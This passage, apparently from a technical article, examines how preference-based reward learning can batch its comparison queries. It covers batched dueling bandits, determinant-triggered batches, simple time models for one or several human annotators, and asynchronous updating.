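Web search companies face a similar choice, since many people use a search engine at once and it can't adapt after every click. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) studies a learner that has to find the best of K options using a total of T noisy comparisons, split into at most B rounds.

Regret measures how far the options shown during learning fall short of the best one. An option's gap is the probability that the best option beats it, minus one half, and each comparison increases regret by the average gap of the two options shown. If the best option beats X 60% of the time and Y 80% of the time, comparing X with Y adds (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2.

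Their simplest algorithm compares every remaining pair of options T^(1/B) times in the first round, T^(2/B) times in the second, and so on. After each round, it eliminates any option that has clearly lost to another. With a million comparisons (T) and six rounds (B), it compares each remaining pair 10 times, then 100, then 1,000. If there are five options, it can't eliminate any after 10 comparisons per pair. After 100, it eliminates any option that loses more than 82% of them to one opponent, and after 1,000, the threshold falls to 60%.

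The price of having few rounds is overshoot. An option that narrowly survives one round stays for the whole of the next, which is T^(1/B) times as long. The same factor appears in the limit on regret, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case, apart from smaller factors. For a million comparisons:

| Rounds B | Factor T^(1/B) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 32 |
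| 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra rounds. Going from two rounds to ten reduces the factor 250-fold, while adding ten more only halves it.

Later that year, *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) tested an improved algorithm on six real datasets, including sushi preferences, Irish election ballots and search rankings. The algorithm made 100,000 or a million comparisons in fewer than 20 rounds. On five of the six datasets, it did about as well as RUCB, an established sequential algorithm. With six more rounds, it beat RUCB on all six datasets and matched RMED, another sequential algorithm, on five.

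Regret and error in a learned reward are different measures. Once only one option remains, the improved algorithm shows the best option next to itself, which adds no regret but gives the learner no information. A reward learner should instead show two poor trajectories whenever the answer would reveal something about w. The bandit model also gives options no features, so comparing two options gives no information about the others. The factor of 1,000 for two rounds therefore doesn't mean that a reward learner with two rounds makes errors 1,000 times as large.

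### Collecting pairs first and asking later

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, bring few-round methods closer to reward learning. Their learner has a linear reward and logistic answers, but it can't pick trajectories from a pool. It has to train a policy and run it to get each one. The algorithm separates this work from the questions:

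1. Draw a random reward function near the current estimate, with more spread in the directions where the learner has little information.
2. Train a policy for that reward, and run it alongside the policy that is best under the current estimate. Store the two trajectories as a candidate query, without asking it.
3. Repeat until the stored pairs would together raise the determinant of the information matrix by a factor of 1 + C.
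4. Select queries from the stored pairs greedily by D-optimal design, stopping early if they reach the determinant that all the pairs would give.
5. Ask the selected queries, in parallel if several people are available, then update the estimate and start a new batch.

The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of stored pairs. With four features of a convenient length and C = 1, the limit is about 32 batches for a thousand pairs and 58 for a hundred thousand. Waiting for the determinant to double raises the limit on regret by a factor of only √(1 + C), or about 1.4.

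The learner can decide when to close a batch without seeing any answers because its matrix adds up ψψᵀ without the factor p(1 − p), treating comparisons like ratings with constant noise. This raises the guaranteed limit on regret, which depends on κ, the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). If scores can differ by as much as 4, κ is about 57 and the limit is about 7.5 times as high as it would be with κ = 1.

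The guarantee is for fewer updates, not fewer comparisons. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, regret of order √T requires a number of comparisons proportional to T. They expect the design step to reduce that number in easier cases, and it did in their one test, a simulated cart balancing a pole. Over 30 iterations and ten runs, they compared asking about every pair immediately, asking in batches, and asking in batches with the design step. All three did about as well as training on the true reward, which took about 4.9 million reward readings. None needed more than 150 comparisons. The version with the design step performed best and needed far fewer comparisons than the other two.

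Balancing a pole is an easy task, and the simulator's reward function supplied the answers. The algorithm still trains a policy for every stored pair, so it reduces the time spent waiting for people to answer more than it reduces computation. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Agarwal and colleagues had already supported parallel queries for dueling bandits in 2022, although Schlaginhaufen and colleagues believe they are the first to do so in this kind of learning, even for dueling bandits.

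### How long does a session take?

For one person answering questions, a simple model shows when batches save time. Let a be the seconds the person takes per answer, c the seconds of computing per round, and n(k) the number of questions the learner needs with batches of k:

total time = n(k)·a + (n(k)/k)·c

The model assumes that c doesn't grow with k and that the person waits while the computer works. For example, if a = 10 seconds and c = 33 seconds (close to the half minute per round estimated for the robot experiments), asking one question at a time takes 10 + 33 = 43 seconds per question, and asking in batches of ten takes 10 + 3.3 = 13.3 seconds. Batches are then faster overall unless they need more than 43/13.3 = 3.2 times as many questions. If computing takes only 0.1 seconds, the times per question are 10.1 and 10.01 seconds, and batches are slower overall if they need even 1% more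 questions.

The search for one of 1,024 thresholds gives exact values of n(k), so it can show how the best batch size moves. The times are in seconds, with ten seconds per answer:

| Batch size k | Questions | Rounds | Total if c = 0.1 | Total if c = 33 | Total if c = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 101 | 430 | 3,100 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 151 | 315 | 1,650 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 300 | 399 | 1,200 |
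| 31 | 62 | 2 | 620 | 686 | 1,220 |

The best batch size is 1 when computing is almost instant, 3 when it takes 33 seconds and 10 when it takes five minutes. Batches work unusually poorly on this problem, so a learner with more features should be able to use larger ones.

For other problems, a designer could assume that the number of questions grows as a power of the batch size, n(k) = n(1)·k^α. The total time is then lowest at

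k = (1 − α)·c / (α·a)

If batches of ten triple the number of questions needed, α is 0.48 and the best size for c = 33 is 3.6, close to the 3 in the table. If they raise it by only 25%, α is 0.10 and the best size is about 31. The published batch-size sweep doesn't include these numbers, but running the learner on simulated users at two batch sizes would give a rough estimate of α. The power law is only a convenient assumption, and it may fail for batch sizes far from the two tested.

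The assumption that c is constant also fails for some methods. If each round takes s seconds of shared work, such as sampling, plus t seconds per query, the time per question is a + t + s/k. Larger batches reduce only s/k, so they barely help a learner that composes each query separately.

### Ten people answering at once

When m people share each batch, a round takes ⌈k/m⌉·a + c seconds, where ⌈k/m⌉ is the largest number of questions that any one of them answers. For ten people, with the same illustrative times:

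| Batch size k | Seconds per round | Seconds per answer | Share of their time spent answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 2% |
| 10 | 43 | 4.3 | 23% |
| 20 | 53 | 2.7 | 38% |
| 100 | 133 | 1.3 | 75% |

When several people answer questions, batching makes sense even if computing takes no time. At c = 0.1, asking one question per round leaves nine of ten people idle and takes 10.1 seconds of elapsed time per answer, compared with 1.01 seconds when each round has ten questions. Batching would be slower only if it needed more than ten times as many questions, though each person's effort still counts if the aim is to reduce labour.

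The formula assumes that everyone works at the same speed, but a round ends only when the slowest person finishes. If answer times vary widely, following an exponential distribution with a mean of ten seconds, the slowest of ten answers takes 29 seconds on average. Giving each person several questions per round evens out some of this variation.

People also want different things, and pooling their answers can hide this. Suppose half the passengers are hurried, with w = (1, 0), and half are cautious, with w = (0, 1). Together they choose A 50% of the time for the query ψ = (2, −2) and 88% of the time for ψ = (2, 2). Only w = (0.5, 0.5) fits both figures. But for ψ = (4, 0), a passenger with this w would choose A 88% of the time, while the group chooses it 74% of the time. No single w describes the group, so updating more often won't remove the error.

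Sometimes no reward function can fit the comparisons. If a third of people rank three trajectories A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that such cycles are likely when developers pool many raters' preferences. They propose skipping the reward model and looking for a mix of behaviours that no alternative beats on average. In this example, that mix chooses each trajectory a third of the time.

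Disagreement among annotators may also remove the benefit of choosing questions well. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the paper's active learner matched or beat other methods on most of 12 simulated tasks when a program supplied consistent answers. On crowdsourced labels from real people, none of the active methods beat its random counterpart, and none predicted the answers well. The paper suggests that the annotators had conflicting preferences but doesn't test this. If active selection doesn't help on such data, updating often to improve the selection won't help either.

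If the learner instead keeps a separate w for each person, everyone has to answer enough questions to reveal their own preferences, so having ten people work in parallel doesn't shorten anyone's session. The one-person time model applies again, though a good starting estimate from earlier users could reduce the number of questions.

### Should batches grow?

The time model counts rounds regardless of when they happen. Forty questions take as long in batches of 4, 6, 10 and 20 as in four batches of ten, so a designer can move updates towards the start without adding time. The algorithms for dueling bandits and the determinant rule of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues both make batches grow in this way. Under the determinant rule, batches grow because each doubling of the determinant needs more pairs than the last. With one feature and equal feature differences, they hold roughly 1, 2, 4 and 8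 pairs.

Whether batches should grow over time depends on the problem. If people make mistakes on close calls, updates seem to matter most early on under the logistic model, which favours starting with small batches. If answers are error-free and only one trade-off is unknown, equal batches are better. With 40 questions, four batches of ten can distinguish 11⁴ = 14,641 values of the trade-off, compared with only 5 × 7 × 11 × 21 = 8,085 for batches of 4, 6, 10 and 20.

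An experiment in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* suggests that updates are more useful later in a session. It compared selection rules on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses over 50 runs. A D-optimal rule that never used the answers did well early on but then improved little. This fits the paper's goal of predicting every pair correctly, since only the answers show which pairs are close enough to need more questions. The experiment compared using the answers with ignoring them, so it doesn't show how batch sizes should change over a session.

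Bıyık and Sadigh suggested smaller first batches for robots but didn't test them. The information gap could replace a fixed schedule, since it closes a batch whenever waiting becomes valuable, but nobody appears to have tried it on human comparisons.

### Computing while the person answers

A person waits less if the computer works while they answer. *Active Learning on Attributed Graphs via Graph Cognizant Logistic Regression* (2020) describes a method for labelling the nodes of a network in which the learner uses earlier labels to choose the next node while the person labels the current one. The time per question falls from a + c to the longer of a and c, so the saving is greatest when the two are about equal.

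The same idea works with batches. With a = 10 and c = 33, four answers take 40 seconds, long enough to prepare the next four questions. The table compares the arrangements for one person:

| Arrangement | Seconds per question | Answers missing when the learner chooses a query |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 43 | 0 |
| One at a time, computing during the answer | 33 | 1 |
| Batches of four | 18 | 0 to 3 |
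| Batches of ten | 13 | 0 to 9 |
| Batches of four, computing during the answers | 10 | 4 to 7 |

Overlapping batches of four remove the wait after the first batch. The learner chooses each query with an average of 5.5 earlier answers missing, compared with 4.5 for ordinary batches of ten, so the loss of information may be similar. It has to account for the queries the person is still answering, or it may repeat a question.

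Because a comparison has only two possible answers, the learner can also prepare a next question for each answer while the person decides, then show the question that applies. This doubles the computing, but each question still takes every earlier answer into account. If two processors each need ten seconds to prepare a question, a person who takes ten seconds to answer never waits. Preparing two questions ahead would take four computations and three ahead would take eight, so the method suits short waits. Neither this method nor overlapping batches seems to have been tested with people teaching a robot.

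### Updating as each answer arrives

When several people answer, the learner can also stop waiting for the slowest. Each time someone finishes, it updates on their answer and gives them a new question while the others continue. According to *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021), annotators work at different speeds, so the choice of question and annotator has to adapt to who is busy.

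With ten people, asynchronous updating keeps everyone at work, but the learner chooses each query while nine answers are still missing. In a synchronised batch of ten, the number missing rises from zero for the first query to nine for the last, an average of 4.5. Asynchronous updating therefore yields somewhat less information per question but more answers per minute.

It also requires fast updates. Ten people who each take ten seconds to answer together produce one answer per second. If an update takes 33 seconds, about 33 answers arrive before it finishes, so the learner is in effect working in batches of 33. Reweighting the existing samples after each answer would keep the estimate roughly current between full updates.

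*Para-active learning* (2013) describes both schedules for computers that search through examples in parallel. In the synchronised version, every computer selects examples with the same model, and the model changes only after all of them have finished. In the asynchronous version, each computer updates its model on the examples waiting in a shared stream of selections, then resumes searching. The paper favours the asynchronous version because a synchronised model changes too rarely. Its workers are computers, however, so the comparison doesn't account for people getting tired, disagreeing about what they want or taking a break partway through a batch.
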